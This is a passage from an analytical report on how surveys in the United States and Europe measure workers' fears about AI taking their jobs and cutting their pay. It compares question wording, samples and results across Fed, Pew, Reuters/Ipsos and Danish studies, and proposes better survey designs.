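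Education made an even larger difference. The index for workers' own jobs was −34.7 among those with a high school diploma or less and +1.0 among those with a postgraduate degree. A score of +1.0 means that only slightly more people agreed than disagreed. It doesn't show how many did either, since 30 percent against 29 gives the same score as 50 against 49.

The Philadelphia Fed's industry results give a rough check on the Boston Fed's, which come from much smaller groups surveyed in the same weeks. The Philadelphia Fed's index on workers' own jobs was highest in information, professional and business services (+7.0), followed by finance, insurance and real estate (−8.5). Education and health services scored −25.7. The Boston Fed also found high worry in information and finance and very little in education. The two surveys differ on leisure, hospitality and the arts, where the Boston Fed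 found high worry but the Philadelphia Fed's index was −18.8, close to the average for all workers. Workers in this sector didn't seem to notice AI more than others did, so the Boston Fed's high figure could be partly due to its small sample.

Construction had the lowest score on workers' own jobs (−41.3), but construction workers still agreed that AI was affecting the job market (+39.5). They may well be right about both, since AI affects the job market if it affects anyone's job.

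### How far Europe and the United States can be compared

The official surveys can't show whether Europeans or Americans are more afraid of AI, because no European survey of workers used the same question as an American one.

| Survey | Date | What workers were asked about | Time frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB | May 2024 | Effect of new technology, including AI, on own job or prospects | Next five years |
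| Boston Fed module | December 2024 and 2025 | Worry about losing own job to AI | None given |
| Federal Reserve Board | October 2025 | Whether AI will improve own career or replace own job | The future |
| Philadelphia Fed | December 2025 to January 2026 | Whether AI affects own job, and the job market | Now |

The two most comparable figures are the ECB's negative answer, at about 20 percent, and the Boston Fed's broader measure of bad outcomes from AI, at about 11 percent in December 2024. The European share is almost twice the American one, but the surveys asked different questions. The ECB's question covered automation as well as AI, set a five-year horizon, and allowed workers only one answer. Any of these could raise or lower the ECB figure by several points, and nobody has tested by how much.

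Rates of AI use are hard to compare across these surveys. The ECB's figure for 2025 is 41 percent of workers and the Board's is 25 percent, but the gap may partly reflect differences in the questions. The Board counted only generative AI used in the previous month. The ECB's 2024 question asked about any artificial intelligence, with no time limit, so it would also count a factory technician who works with image-recognition software or an office worker who tried a chatbot once, months earlier.

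*Mind the Gap* (Deming, Fuchs-Schündeln and Jessen, 2026) combines surveys of workers and firms from 2025 and 2026. It finds large gaps in AI use between the United States and Europe, and among European countries. Differences in the mix of workers and the kinds of firms that employ them account for an important share of these gaps, and AI use is higher where firms actively encourage it. A comparison of attitudes would have to allow for the same factors. A country with more young graduates working for firms that promote AI will probably have more optimists, even if comparable workers elsewhere are just as optimistic.

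The wording does allow us to compare patterns within each place. In the euro area in 2024 and in the United States in 2025, people who used AI at work were more hopeful about what it would do for them than people who didn't. Users in both places also reported similar benefits. In August 2026, 47 percent of euro area users reported better-quality work, compared with 52 percent of American users in October 2025.

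## Polls and online samples of workers

Newspaper reports on AI and jobs usually rely on polls, which produce much higher figures than the Boston Fed's one worker in ten. Most of these polls cover something broader than the respondent's own job, such as national employment, and many include people who don't work.

### Jobs in the country over 20 years

In June 2026, 71 percent of American adults thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in August 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The share expecting more jobs stayed at 5 percent. Detailed results from Pew Research Center (2026) show that the share answering "will not make much difference" fell from 14 to 10 percent and the share answering "not sure" fell from 16 to 14 percent.

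Like the Boston Fed's question about cuts in an industry, this one counts a loss of any size, so the trend can't show whether people who already expected a loss now expect a larger one.

Growing concern about AI in general doesn't seem to explain the rise. Between the same two surveys, the share of adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life went from 51 to 52 percent. Among people aged 50 to 64, that share fell from 56 to 47 percent, while the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 69 to 72 percent. Adults under 30 changed most on both questions, with the share more concerned than excited rising from 39 to 55 percent and the share expecting fewer jobs from 61 to 73 percent.

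Both surveys drew on Pew's American Trends Panel, whose members stay for years and answer many polls. But Pew publishes the results as separate snapshots, and it invited only 4,069 members in June 2026. The seven-point rise could therefore be the net result of much larger shifts in both directions.

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same 1,241 American adults in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, asking both times whether AI's impact on the country over ten years would be positive or negative. Their report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives a correlation of 0.64 between people's first and second answers, where 1 would mean that the first answer predicted the second perfectly. So many people changed their answer within four months, although the negative share fell by only about 2 points. Some had changed their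 minds, and others probably answered a vague question differently on a different day. Following the same people also cut the margin of error on the change from 4.8 points to 3.7.

Pew recruits its panel by drawing addresses at random, but few of the people it approaches end up taking its surveys. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) reports a response rate of 86 percent for June 2026, but this counts only the panel members invited that month. Of every 1,000 people Pew approached to join the panel, about 120 answered the recruitment survey, 89 agreed to join, 36 were still active in June and 31 took part. To make up for this, Pew weights the answers by the usual age, race and education, and also by how often people use the internet, whether they volunteer and how they voted.

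Pessimism about jobs extends beyond the United States. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports the same balance of opinion from a 37-country survey.

### The household and the respondent's own job

In the same month as the Pew survey, 53 percent of the 4,531 American adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said they worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work. Another 37 percent didn't worry at all, and 10 percent were unsure or didn't answer, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026).

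Asking about the whole household makes sense in a study of spending. A nurse whose husband writes advertising copy may put off buying a car because she is worried about his job, even if her own is safe. But a question about any job in the household produces a higher figure than a question about one job. If people worried about 30 percent of the jobs in their homes, and worries about each partner's job were unrelated, 51 percent of two-earner couples would have at least one job to worry about.

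The question also makes differences between people harder to see. Worry varied little by age, gender or education in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, whereas the Boston Fed found more worry among graduates. If a graduate with a threatened job lives with a partner who left school at 18, both may say they are worried because of the graduate's job.

Political party made more difference. About 61 percent of Democrats worried about jobs in their household, compared with 47 percent of Republicans. Reuters points out that Democrats attract more college graduates, but that can't explain much of the gap if worry hardly varied with education. Some respondents' answers probably reflected their opinion of AI, or of how the government is handling it, as well as their own household's prospects.

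Questions about the respondent's own job give lower figures, though the wording still matters a great deal. In February and March 2026, 29 percent of adults in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's panel worried that they could lose their job or some of their hours to AI. Since 30 percent of the sample weren't working, that is about 41 percent of workers. Most of the worried workers were only "somewhat worried". About 14 percent of all workers were "very worried", close to the Boston Fed's figure for December 2025.

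The polling company Gallup asks workers about technology in general. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reports that 27 percent worried technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier.

Ipsos got a far lower number in mid-June 2026, days after the Reuters poll, in a survey of the labour force for Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive advocacy group. The *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026) asked 1,309 employed people which of five statements came closest to their view, and only 6 percent chose "AI will replace my job". Another 34 percent thought AI would improve their job, 34 percent expected no effect, and 24 percent thought it would make their job worse without replacing it.

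| Survey | Date | Who answered | What they were asked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | June 2026 | All adults | Worry that AI could put someone in the household out of work | 53% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026 | Adults with a job | Worry about losing job or hours to AI | About 41% |
| Saad | 2026 | Workers | Worry that technology could make their job obsolete | 27% |
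| Boston Fed | December 2025 | Workers | Worry about losing job to AI (4 or 5 out of 5) | 10% |
| Ipsos | June 2026 | Employed people | AI will replace their job | 6% |

These results are more consistent than they seem. A paralegal who sees a 30 percent chance of losing her job to software can honestly say she is worried and still answer no when asked whether AI will replace her, because she can worry about a possibility but would say it "will" happen only if she were nearly certain.

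Like the Boston Fed's module, the Ipsos survey found a gap between how respondents see their own work and everyone else's. In their own line of work, 36 percent said AI was having a positive impact and 28 percent a negative one, but 67 percent said AI would make the experience of workers in the US economy worse. The same 1,533 people answered both questions, so the gap can't come from a difference between samples. The wording may explain part of it, because the pessimistic option for the economy combined lost jobs with greater pressure to produce, and anyone who expected either one had reason to choose it.

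### An average of one in five

Hartley and three other economists asked US workers for the percent chance that they would lose their job to generative AI within two years. They ran the survey every quarter from December 2024 to March 2026. It is a repeated cross-section with 25,146 respondents over six waves, about 7,500 of whom used generative AI at work.

The average answer was 20 percent. Workers who used generative AI in their job averaged 25 percent and other workers 18 percent. The overall average is high compared with the New York Fed panel's estimate of about 15 percent for losing a job for any reason, though that estimate covers one year and the 20 percent covers two.

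Most non-users see little or no danger, but a large minority see a serious one. The average answer among non-users was 18 percent, yet 53 percent of them answered below 5 percent. For every 100 non-users, the answers add up to 1,800. The 53 who answered below 5 can contribute at most 265 of that, so the other 47 must average about 33 percent or more.

Users' answers are less lopsided, with 40 percent of users answering below 5 percent and 10 percent answering above 50 percent. Similarly, SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, found in 2025 that a majority of 20,262 US workers put the chance that automation or generative AI would displace their job within five years at 10 percent or less.

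The 20 percent figure has no earlier equivalent. Hartley and colleagues left the question out of the first wave, and in the next four they put it only to people who used generative AI at work. Other workers first answered it in March 2026. The survey therefore can't show whether workers as a whole became more afraid during 2025, when the Boston Fed's share of worried workers doubled. The gap between users and non-users in March 2026 may also have been wider than seven points, if the users' 25 percent includes answers from early 2025 and fear has risen since.

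For anyone who has never heard of generative AI, the questionnaire also ends before the question about job loss. These people probably see little risk from it, so including them would lower the average somewhat.

### Who answers a Dynata survey

Hartley and colleagues describe their sample as a "probabilistic draw" from Dynata, a company that supplies respondents for market research. But Dynata's *Panel quality as a core value* (2026) describes the company's recruitment methods as "non-probabilistic". People join through airline and hotel loyalty schemes, online advertisements or partner websites, and they earn rewards such as loyalty points for answering. Even if the draw was random, it was made from people who had chosen to join the panel, so it isn't a random sample of the wider population. By the definitions used here, this is an opt-in sample, even with 25,000 respondents.

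The economists reweight the answers to match working people in the November 2024 Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey. They give more weight to groups underrepresented in the sample, based on sex, age, race and whether people have a bachelor's degree. The weights don't correct for differences between survey takers and other people in the same group. For example, people who take surveys for air miles may hear more about AI, or have less secure jobs, than others of the same age and education. Unlike Pew's weights, these also don't adjust for how often people go online.

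Having too many AI users in the sample would change the average chance of job loss only slightly. The economists put the share of workers using generative AI at work in the mid-to-high 30s in late 2025, while the Federal Reserve Board found 25 percent using it in a given month. Lowering the share from 35 to 25 percent would reduce the average by less than a point, because users and non-users are only seven points apart. The average would be much further off if both groups in the sample were more anxious than workers in general. Comparisons between workers in the survey are therefore more reliable than the 20 percent average, which depends on how well the sample resembles the workforce.

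### Hours of use and kinds of task

Workers in occupations with higher exposure scores put their chance of losing their job to AI at 21 percent, compared with 16 percent for workers in less exposed occupations. Among people who use AI at work, those who use it ten more hours a week give estimates 3.2 percentage points higher, even when compared with workers of the same gender, race, age, education and broad occupational group. The median user spends five hours a week using AI.

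Hartley and colleagues suggest that people learn what AI can do by using it. An analyst who has software write her reports every day may know better how good they are than a colleague who tried it once. If so, workers have learned something that hasn't yet led to more layoffs, as the same paper finds no significant rise in layoffs in exposed occupations. But the link could arise another way. A firm that plans to shrink its staff may push those who remain to use AI more, which would increase both their hours and their fear. Hartley and colleagues question each person only once, so they can't tell which came first.

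They also asked users which of 35 kinds of task they used AI for, then compared the more fearful half of users with the less fearful half.

| Task | More fearful users | Less fearful users |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 33.9% | 48.5% |
| Learning strategies | 17.3% | 21.3% |
| Technology design | 18.9% | 12.9% |
| Programming | 16.9% | 12.8% |
| Equipment maintenance | 9.6% | 5.2% |

The economists' explanation is that writing is usually a side task, so a tool that drafts emails helps a worker finish her main work faster. Programming is more often the job itself, so a programmer who watches AI write working code sees it doing the work she is paid to do.

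The paper's figures for single occupations don't fully fit this pattern. Software developers who used AI put their risk at 26.4 percent on average, barely above the 25 percent for all users. Lawyers and marketing agents are both among the occupations that most often use AI for writing, but lawyers who used it gave an average of 11 percent, compared with 38 percent for marketing agents. The survey reached only 14 marketing agents, so their figure could be far off. The contrast still makes sense, because a marketing agent may be selling the text itself, while a lawyer's client is also paying for her judgement and her right to appear in court. How AI affects workers' sense of security may depend less on the task than on whether the task is what the customer is buying.

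Careless answers could produce part of the same pattern. People who click through a survey for points will tick rare tasks too often and common ones too seldom, and a random number between 0 and 100 will usually put them in the more fearful half. In the table, the more fearful users report rare tasks more often and writing less often. The economists did include attention checks, one of which tells people to choose purple after a sentence about green grass. Carelessness is also unlikely to explain the whole gap in writing. Even if no careless respondent ticked "writing", at least three in ten of the more fearful group would have to be careless for its attentive members to have used AI for writing as often as the less fearful group did.

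## What workers expect AI to do to their pay and household finances

Surveys ask far more often whether people will lose their jobs to AI than whether it will change what they earn. Hartley and colleagues ask for the percent chance of losing a job to AI, and the Philadelphia Fed's statement covers "job and career opportunities" without mentioning pay. The Boston Fed asks about losing income, but it counts those respondents in a wider group that includes people who expect to lose their jobs. No large household survey appears to have published the percentage by which workers expect AI to raise or lower their pay.

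Asking workers only whether AI will replace them misses pay cuts among those who keep their jobs, which may turn out to be more common than dismissals. A translator whose agency now pays her a lower rate to correct machine drafts can truthfully tell a pollster that AI won't replace her, and a lawyer who expects the same software to double her fees can give the same answer.

The New York Fed's panel has answered two sets of rather vague questions about AI and money. Economists have developed much more precise questions about future earnings, but those don't mention AI.

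### Fewer jobs, and perhaps the same wages

The first set went out in February 2024. Liberty Street Economics' *Exposure to Generative AI and Expectations About Inequality* (2024), by Natalia Emanuel and Emma Harrington, describes respondents with a median age of 49, of whom 57 percent had a job and just over 39 percent had a college degree. About 31 percent had used a generative AI tool, mostly to get information and advice. Only 39 percent of these users, or 12 percent of the whole sample, had used one for work, so most of the answers about wages came from people who had never tried the tools in a job.

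Of all respondents, 43 percent thought the tools would reduce the number of jobs, and 47 percent thought wages wouldn't change. Emanuel and Harrington conclude that people expected fewer jobs and no effect on wages. But neither was a majority view, and because the two shares add up to only 90 percent, it is possible that no respondent held both.

Their post doesn't report how many of the other 53 percent expected higher wages and how many expected lower wages either, so it's unclear whether Americans were hopeful or gloomy about pay in early 2024. It also doesn't specify whether respondents had their own wages in mind or everyone's.

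People who had used the tools held much the same views on wages as people who hadn't, but they were more pessimistic about inequality. Fifty-three percent of users expected more inequality in the next generation than today, compared with 33 percent of non-users and about 39 percent of the whole sample. The gap remained after Emanuel and Harrington allowed for other differences between the groups, though they note that pessimists may be more inclined to try the tools. Yet half of users thought AI could help them learn useful skills, compared with 23 percent of non-users.

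Workers who expect their wages to stay the same may also expect more inequality, because AI could eliminate some jobs without changing pay in the rest, or its gains could go to owners instead of staff. In the Ipsos survey of June 2026, more than half of respondents thought AI at work would only or mostly benefit business owners and executives, and 6 percent thought it would benefit workers, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. About 40 percent of those earning $100,000 or more expected AI to make their own job better and easier, more than twice the share among those earning under $50,000. Groundwork Collaborative, which commissioned the survey, reports that 10 percent of the lower-paid group expected AI to replace their job, compared with 5 percent of high earners.

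### Household finances in one year and in five

The Boston Fed's December 2024 module went to mostly different people from those on the panel in February, since members serve for at most 12 months. When asked whether AI would affect their financial well-being, about 10 percent of respondents expected it to leave them worse off over the next 12 months, and 21 percent over the next one to five years.

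Financial well-being covers much more than pay. AI could leave a retired teacher worse off if it lowered the value of the shares in her pension fund, or if her son lost his job to it and moved back in. That may be why the 21 percent who expected to be worse off is nearly double the 11 percent of workers in the same module who expected AI to harm them at work. The answers still varied with people's work. At both horizons, more than 30 percent of people in leisure services expected to be worse off. Nobody in educational services expected it within the year.

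Bracha and Tang write that everyone who expected AI to harm their finances at the longer horizon also expected harm within a year. This is an error, because 21 percent expected harm at the longer horizon and only 10 percent expected it within a year. They probably meant the reverse, that everyone who expected harm within a year also expected it later. On that reading, about 11 percent of respondents expected AI to harm their finances later but not within a year.

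Bracha and Tang compare these figures with the University of Michigan's survey for the same month, which asks people about their future finances without naming a cause. In that survey, 24 percent expected to be worse off in a year and 22 percent in five years. They say the similarity between the five-year figure and their own 21 percent is consistent with AI being a major factor in long-term pessimism.

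The Boston Fed's 21 percent and Michigan's 22 percent are just as consistent with AI being a minor reason people expect to be worse off as with it being a major one. The two surveys had different respondents, and a person can belong to either group without belonging to the other. A 30-year-old illustrator might expect AI to push down her rates but still expect to be better off in five years because she will have paid off her student loan. She would be in the Boston Fed's group but not Michigan's. Even if the same 100 people had answered both questions with the same results, the two groups might not overlap at all.

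| Overlap between the two groups | People in both | Share of the 22 general pessimists who expect harm from AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| What chance alone would produce | About 5 | 21% |
| The most possible | 21 | 95% |

The published shares would be the same in all three cases. Even in the last case, each pessimist might have been thinking mostly about rent or a health problem, and only a little about AI.

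The share expecting harm from AI doubled between the one-year question and the longer-term one, but the share expecting to be worse off for any reason slipped from 24 to 22 percent. This is a reason to doubt that AI is driving long-term pessimism, because we would then expect the total to rise as well, unless other worries faded by as much. Those worries may have faded, since people often expect high prices or debt to pass. But it is at least as likely that many who expected AI to hurt their finances in a few years also expected something else to make up for it.

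The Boston Fed could make a better comparison within its own panel, because the people who answered its question about AI had also answered the New York Fed's monthly question about their family's finances in 12 months. Matching the two answers would show how many of those pessimistic about their finances also expected harm from AI, at least for the coming year. If the panel resembled Michigan's sample, that share could be no higher than 10 in 24.

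### How to ask about future earnings

The answer "worse off" doesn't show how much worse off a worker expects to be, so economists who study earnings ask for amounts. The labour market module of the New York Fed's panel has some of the most detailed questions.

Panel members answer this module every March, July and November, so each can answer it at most three times. Some questions are about a person's current job. One, as quoted by the Minneapolis Fed, asks what she would earn in ten years if she stayed in that job. Others are about jobs she might be offered. *Subjective Earnings and Employment Dynamics* (Arellano, Attanasio and colleagues, 2026) explains how these questions work.

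A paralegal, for example, might expect the best job offer she gets in the next four months to pay $50,000. The survey then asks her for the percent chance that it will pay less than $40,000, between $40,000 and $45,000, and so on in $5,000 steps, each a tenth of her estimate, up to more than $60,000. The six chances must add up to 100. The survey then asks how likely she would be to accept an offer in each range.

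Asking workers how likely they think different salary offers are can pick up changes that a single best guess would miss. If a paralegal's best guess stays at $50,000 from March to July, but the chance she gives of an offer under $45,000 rises from 10 to 30 percent, she has become much less sure of what her skills are worth. Expected offers may also fall before workers' current pay does, since law firms that bought AI software could start offering new paralegals less long before her own employer cut her salary.

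Arellano and colleagues use the answers to separate risk from lasting differences between people. Always earning more than one's neighbours isn't a risk, and neither is having found an unusually suitable job. Volatility in the earnings they simulate from their model averages 13 percent, and falls to 7.7 percent once they remove these differences. This research is behind De Nardi's claim that events such as a new technology matter less to workers' earnings than economists had thought. But the answers were collected from March 2014 to November 2019, ending three years before ChatGPT, so they don't show how much risk workers now see in AI. Repeating the analysis on newer answers could.

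### Staying, quitting and being laid off

The New York Fed's monthly earnings question assumes that respondents keep their jobs, so it leaves out the losses that follow a layoff. In *Subjective Earnings Risk*, Caplin, Gregory and colleagues (2026) ask separately about staying, quitting and being laid off. They surveyed a random sample of Danes in January 2021 and analysed the answers of the 10,942 who had jobs.

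Respondents first gave the percent chance that during 2021 they would stay with their employer, be laid off, quit, or leave for another reason. Those who saw some chance of a layoff estimated how likely they would be to have work again within 1, 3, 12 and 24 months, and then the lowest and highest amounts they might earn in their first year in the new job. The screen divided that range into six equal parts, and they spread 20 balls among the parts, each ball standing for a 5 percent chance. They did the same for quitting, and for staying if they thought it possible.

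| | Average chance | Expected change in annual pay | Expected time out of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 83% | +3% | None |
| Quit | 11% | +7% | 4.5 months |
| Layoff | 6% | −11% | 6.8 months |

The 11 percent pay cut after a layoff begins only when the worker starts a new job. A worker on $100,000 who loses her job on January 1, spends 6.8 months out of work and then earns 11 percent less will make about $39,000 that year before any benefits, compared with $103,000 if she keeps her job.

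Suppose AI doubles workers' estimated chance of a layoff from 6 to 12 percent, lowers their chance of staying by the same 6 percentage points, and changes nothing else. On these figures, the average worker's expected earnings for the year would fall by nearly 4 percent of her pay, but answers to the New York Fed's same-job question would not change. A survey of how people expect AI to affect their income therefore has to ask about leaving a job as well as staying in it.

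Denmark is also a good place to check such forecasts, because researchers can link each person's answers to official records of their later earnings. Caplin and colleagues ranked respondents by the earnings growth they expected, divided them into 20 equal groups and compared each group's expected growth with its actual growth in 2021. Over most of the range the match was close to one for one, so a group that expected 10 percentage points more growth than another got about 10 points more.

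Individual forecasts may still have been wrong, since errors in both directions cancel out within a group. But respondents clearly knew a good deal about their own futures that records don't show. If one nurse is sure her pay will rise by 10 percent and another is sure hers will fall by 10 percent because she is cutting her hours, neither faces any risk. A researcher with only the records would see a wide spread in their pay changes and mistake it for risk. Caplin and colleagues find that the risk people see in their own earnings is two to six times smaller than the records imply.

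Workers would probably not be as good at forecasting the effect of AI. They tend to know about a promised promotion or a contract that is about to end, but they have no advance notice of what a new model will be able to do or how their employer will use it. Also, 2021 was a good year for Danish workers, with employment rising to about 5 percent above its pre-pandemic level.

### What workers report so far

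Another Danish study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), asked workers the question that household surveys leave out, though only about the past. Its survey, held in late 2024, asked about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, from accountants to teachers, whether AI chatbots had affected their earnings and, if so, by how much. Among users, 97.7 percent said chatbots had made no difference, as did 99.5 percent of non-users. Users' estimates, averaged across everyone in an occupation, ranged from zero to half a percent.

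Official records support them. Humlum and Vestergaard followed the same workers' monthly earnings from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 until December 2024, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users. They ruled out an average effect on earnings larger than 2 percent in either direction, even among people who used chatbots every day.

Users earned about 9 percent more than non-users if their employer encouraged them to use chatbots and 4 percent more if it didn't, but the gaps were just as large before chatbots existed. A clerk who notices that the best-paid people in her office all use ChatGPT could easily conclude that it will raise her pay, and say so in a survey.

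The only users whose pay changed were those who switched occupations. Their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes between November 2022 and December 2024. People often change jobs for better pay, so chatbots may have had little to do with it. But if AI helps people move into better-paid work, a question about pay in the same job would not capture that either.

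In a 2026 YouGov survey, about 9 percent of employed American adults reported a promotion or other advancement related to AI, according to Holy Cross Magazine's *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?*. This is well above the 2.3 percent of Danish users who saw any effect on their earnings, but "related to AI" is a loose phrase, and the Americans had had more time to see effects. Other workers may not have asked for more money yet. Even among the American workers surest that AI had made them more productive, only 14 percent told Bracha and colleagues that they had become more likely to ask for a raise.

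In the German Business Panel's 2025 survey of tax advisors, employers expected an average wage change of 6.3 percent, though their answers varied widely. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) finds that employers who updated their beliefs about automation came to expect higher wage growth. Their staff may not share that expectation, since an employer who expects to pay more per person may also expect to hire fewer people, and junior workers who are unsure of keeping their jobs have little reason to count on a raise.

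## Whether the questions measure expectations about AI

Across four survey results from November 2025 to June 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to cause job losses, or worried that it would, ranged from 10 to 62 percent.

| Survey | Whose job | Answer that counts | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracha and colleagues | The respondent's own | Worry of 4 or 5 out of 5 | Workers | 10% |
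| Reuters | Anyone's in the household | Worry | All adults | 53% |
| Bracha and colleagues | Anyone's in the industry | Layoffs or fewer workers, however few | Workers | 60% |
| Liberty Street Economics | Anyone's in the country | Any rise in unemployment within 12 months | All household heads | 62% |

Much of this range can arise without respondents disagreeing. A dispatcher at a freight company might put her chance of losing her job to AI at 5 percent and answer 2 out of 5 on worry. She might also worry about her husband, who translates manuals, and expect her industry to cut a few clerks and the national unemployment rate to rise by a tenth of a point. She would be outside the 10 percent but among the 53, 60 and 62 percent, and her beliefs would be consistent.

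### Safer than everyone else

Wording may not explain the whole gap, because people also tend to think misfortune is more likely to happen to others. In the classic demonstration, Neil Weinstein's *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events* (1980), American college students on average rated themselves less likely than their classmates to experience a range of bad events, including being fired from a job.

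The best evidence that something similar happens with AI comes from the Philadelphia Fed's survey, in which 27 percent of workers agreed that AI was affecting their own job and career, while 62.9 percent agreed that it was affecting the job market. The same people rated both statements on the same scale, so differences in sample or scale can't explain the gap. The gap was much narrower among top executives, whose agree-minus-disagree score was +5.1 for themselves and +46.1 for the market, than among staff who manage nobody (−24.5 and +50.6). Executives know what their firms plan to do with AI and most staff don't, so some of the apparent optimism could come from not knowing those plans.

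Still, a majority can be right to feel safer than average. Among the workers Hartley and colleagues surveyed who didn't use generative AI in their jobs, 53 percent put their risk below 5 percent, while the average was 18 percent. If those answers were all correct, more than half of the group would be safer than average. So a poll in which most people call their own job safe and the typical job unsafe doesn't prove that anyone is biased. To find a bias, researchers have to compare the average risk people give for themselves with the average risk the same people give for a typical worker like them.

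Besides the own-job question, Hartley and colleagues ask for the chance that "at least one of your coworkers" will lose their job to generative AI within two years, and they put the two questions in random order. They don't report the answers, and the phrase "at least one" would make them hard to use. Someone with ten coworkers who thinks that she and each of them face an independent 5 percent risk should answer 5 for herself and 40 for the coworkers. A better version would ask her to imagine 100 people who do her kind of work and estimate how many of them will lose their jobs to AI, which would put both answers on the same scale.

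### How much job loss workers blame on AI

In December 2025, workers in the New York Fed's panel put their chance of losing their job within 12 months, for any reason, at 15.2 percent on average. Workers in Hartley and colleagues' survey put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20 percent on average. If the 15.2 percent risk stayed the same for two years, the chance of losing a job at some point in that period would be about 28 percent (1 − 0.848²). If 20 of those 28 points were due to AI, it would account for about seven tenths of the job loss that workers expect.

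If AI adds to the other risks, then bankruptcies, recessions, relocations and bad managers together would have to produce only about a 5 percent risk of job loss a year. The panel's average since 2013 is a little over 14 percent, and most of that period came before chatbots were a concern. So either workers now think ordinary layoffs are nearly two-thirds less likely, even though their confidence about finding a new job is well below normal, or the AI figure isn't part of the overall figure.

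Hartley and colleagues compare their two-year figure for job loss from AI with one-year estimates of 16 to 18 percent for job loss of any kind, and say the two are similar in size. At the same annual rate, those one-year estimates become 29 to 33 percent over two years. AI would still account for more than 60 percent of job loss of any kind.

The 28 percent is, if anything, too high, because it assumes that everyone faces the same risk. If one worker in five faced a 60 percent risk each year and the other four faced 4 percent, the yearly average would still be 15.2 percent. But most of the high-risk workers would lose a job in the first year, so they would add fewer losses in the second. The two-year figure would drop to 23 percent, and AI's implied share would rise to 87 percent. Workers in the panel also gave a 17.5 percent chance of quitting within the year, which would lower the two-year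 figure further, because someone who has quit can no longer lose that job.

Part of the gap comes from who answered. The New York Fed asks only people who work for someone else about losing their jobs, whereas Hartley and colleagues include freelancers and other self-employed people, some of whom, such as copywriters, may already be losing work to AI. This difference alone can't explain the gap. If one in ten of their respondents were self-employed and gave an average of 40 percent, the rest would still average about 18 percent.

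A well-tested psychological explanation for the remainder is that naming a specific cause brings it to mind, and people judge an event likelier when they can easily picture how it would happen. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler report asking Stanford students to estimate the chance that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes. The average answer was 58 percent. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73 percent. In *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions* (1993), Eric Johnson and colleagues found that people were willing to pay more for flight insurance that covered only death from terrorism than for insurance that covered death from any cause.

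A worker asked about losing her job probably thinks of her boss and her employer's orders, but the words "due to generative AI" probably make her think of the news. Several big companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Verizon, have named AI as one cause of their job cuts since 2025, according to Hartley and colleagues. Just before the question about job loss, respondents also see definitions of generative AI and say whether they have heard of it. No question covers the chance of losing a job for any reason, so respondents aren't prompted to keep their estimate of the AI risk within that total.

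Answers from workers in less exposed occupations are a further sign that responses are inflated. These workers put the chance of losing a job to AI at 16 percent, only five points below the 21 percent in the more exposed half. If the question cleanly measured AI risk, their answers should be close to zero. The less exposed half does include some office work, and a warehouse worker may count robots as AI, but 16 percent is more than the whole panel usually gives for losing a job to all causes in a year.

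The remedy is to ask for the total risk of job loss first and AI's share second. A paralegal might put her chance of losing her job within two years, for any reason, at 28 percent. The survey would then ask her to suppose she has lost it and to give the chance that AI was the main reason. If she answers 25 percent, her chance of losing the job mainly because of AI is 25 percent of 28 percent, or 7 percent. This figure can't exceed her total risk because it is calculated as a share of it.

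This doesn't fully solve the problem, because AI is still the only cause the second question names. Listing others, such as falling sales, a move abroad or a merger, would help, though Tversky and Koehler's result implies that a long list would lower AI's share, just as naming only AI raises it. In the Danish survey of earnings risk, people spread 20 balls over possible outcomes, and that format could be adapted to divide a layoff risk among causes. Better still, researchers could ask a random half of a survey's sample the AI question first and the other half the question about the total first. The difference between the halves would measure the effect of question order, which nobody has yet published for AI and jobs.

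The Boston Fed's statement about worry also attributes job loss to AI, but its answers aren't percentages, so this arithmetic doesn't apply. A cruder check is possible because everyone who answers the bank's module also belongs to the New York Fed's panel and answers its question about losing a job for any reason. *Informal Work and Official Employment Statistics* (Bracha and Burke, 2023) merged the panel's economic expectations into earlier years of the same module. If workers who worry about AI gave the same 15 percent chance of losing a job as everyone else, the statement would be measuring unease about the technology rather than an expectation of losing a job.

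### Two Decembers, two sets of people

Bracha and Burke found no one who had completed the module in two consecutive Decembers between 2015 and 2022, so they treated each year as an independent sample. The AI questions likewise can't show how a person's answers change from one December to the next.

About 85 percent of panel members answer the module in a typical year, but only 72.4 percent did in December 2020. A drop like this can bias results if the people who skip the module differ from those who answer it. A comparison of two separate samples can't use the same people's earlier answers to help correct for that bias.

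Asking the AI questions twice within members' 12 months on the survey would produce true panel data. New members skip the modules in their first month, so they can answer for 11 months. If the Boston Fed repeated its questions after three months, about eight in eleven of the original respondents would still be on the survey, or about 490 of the roughly 680 workers in a wave. After six months about 310 would remain, and after a year none. Shorter gaps keep more people but give them less time to change their minds. Of the 310, only about 30 would have been worried at first, which is enough to tell whether half of them had stopped worrying but too few to tell what kind of worker had.

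The full sample is large enough that chance is a poor explanation for the doubling in worry. Based on the Boston Fed's counts, the rise is more than three standard errors, and it would still be 2.9 standard errors if the survey's weights increased the variance by half.

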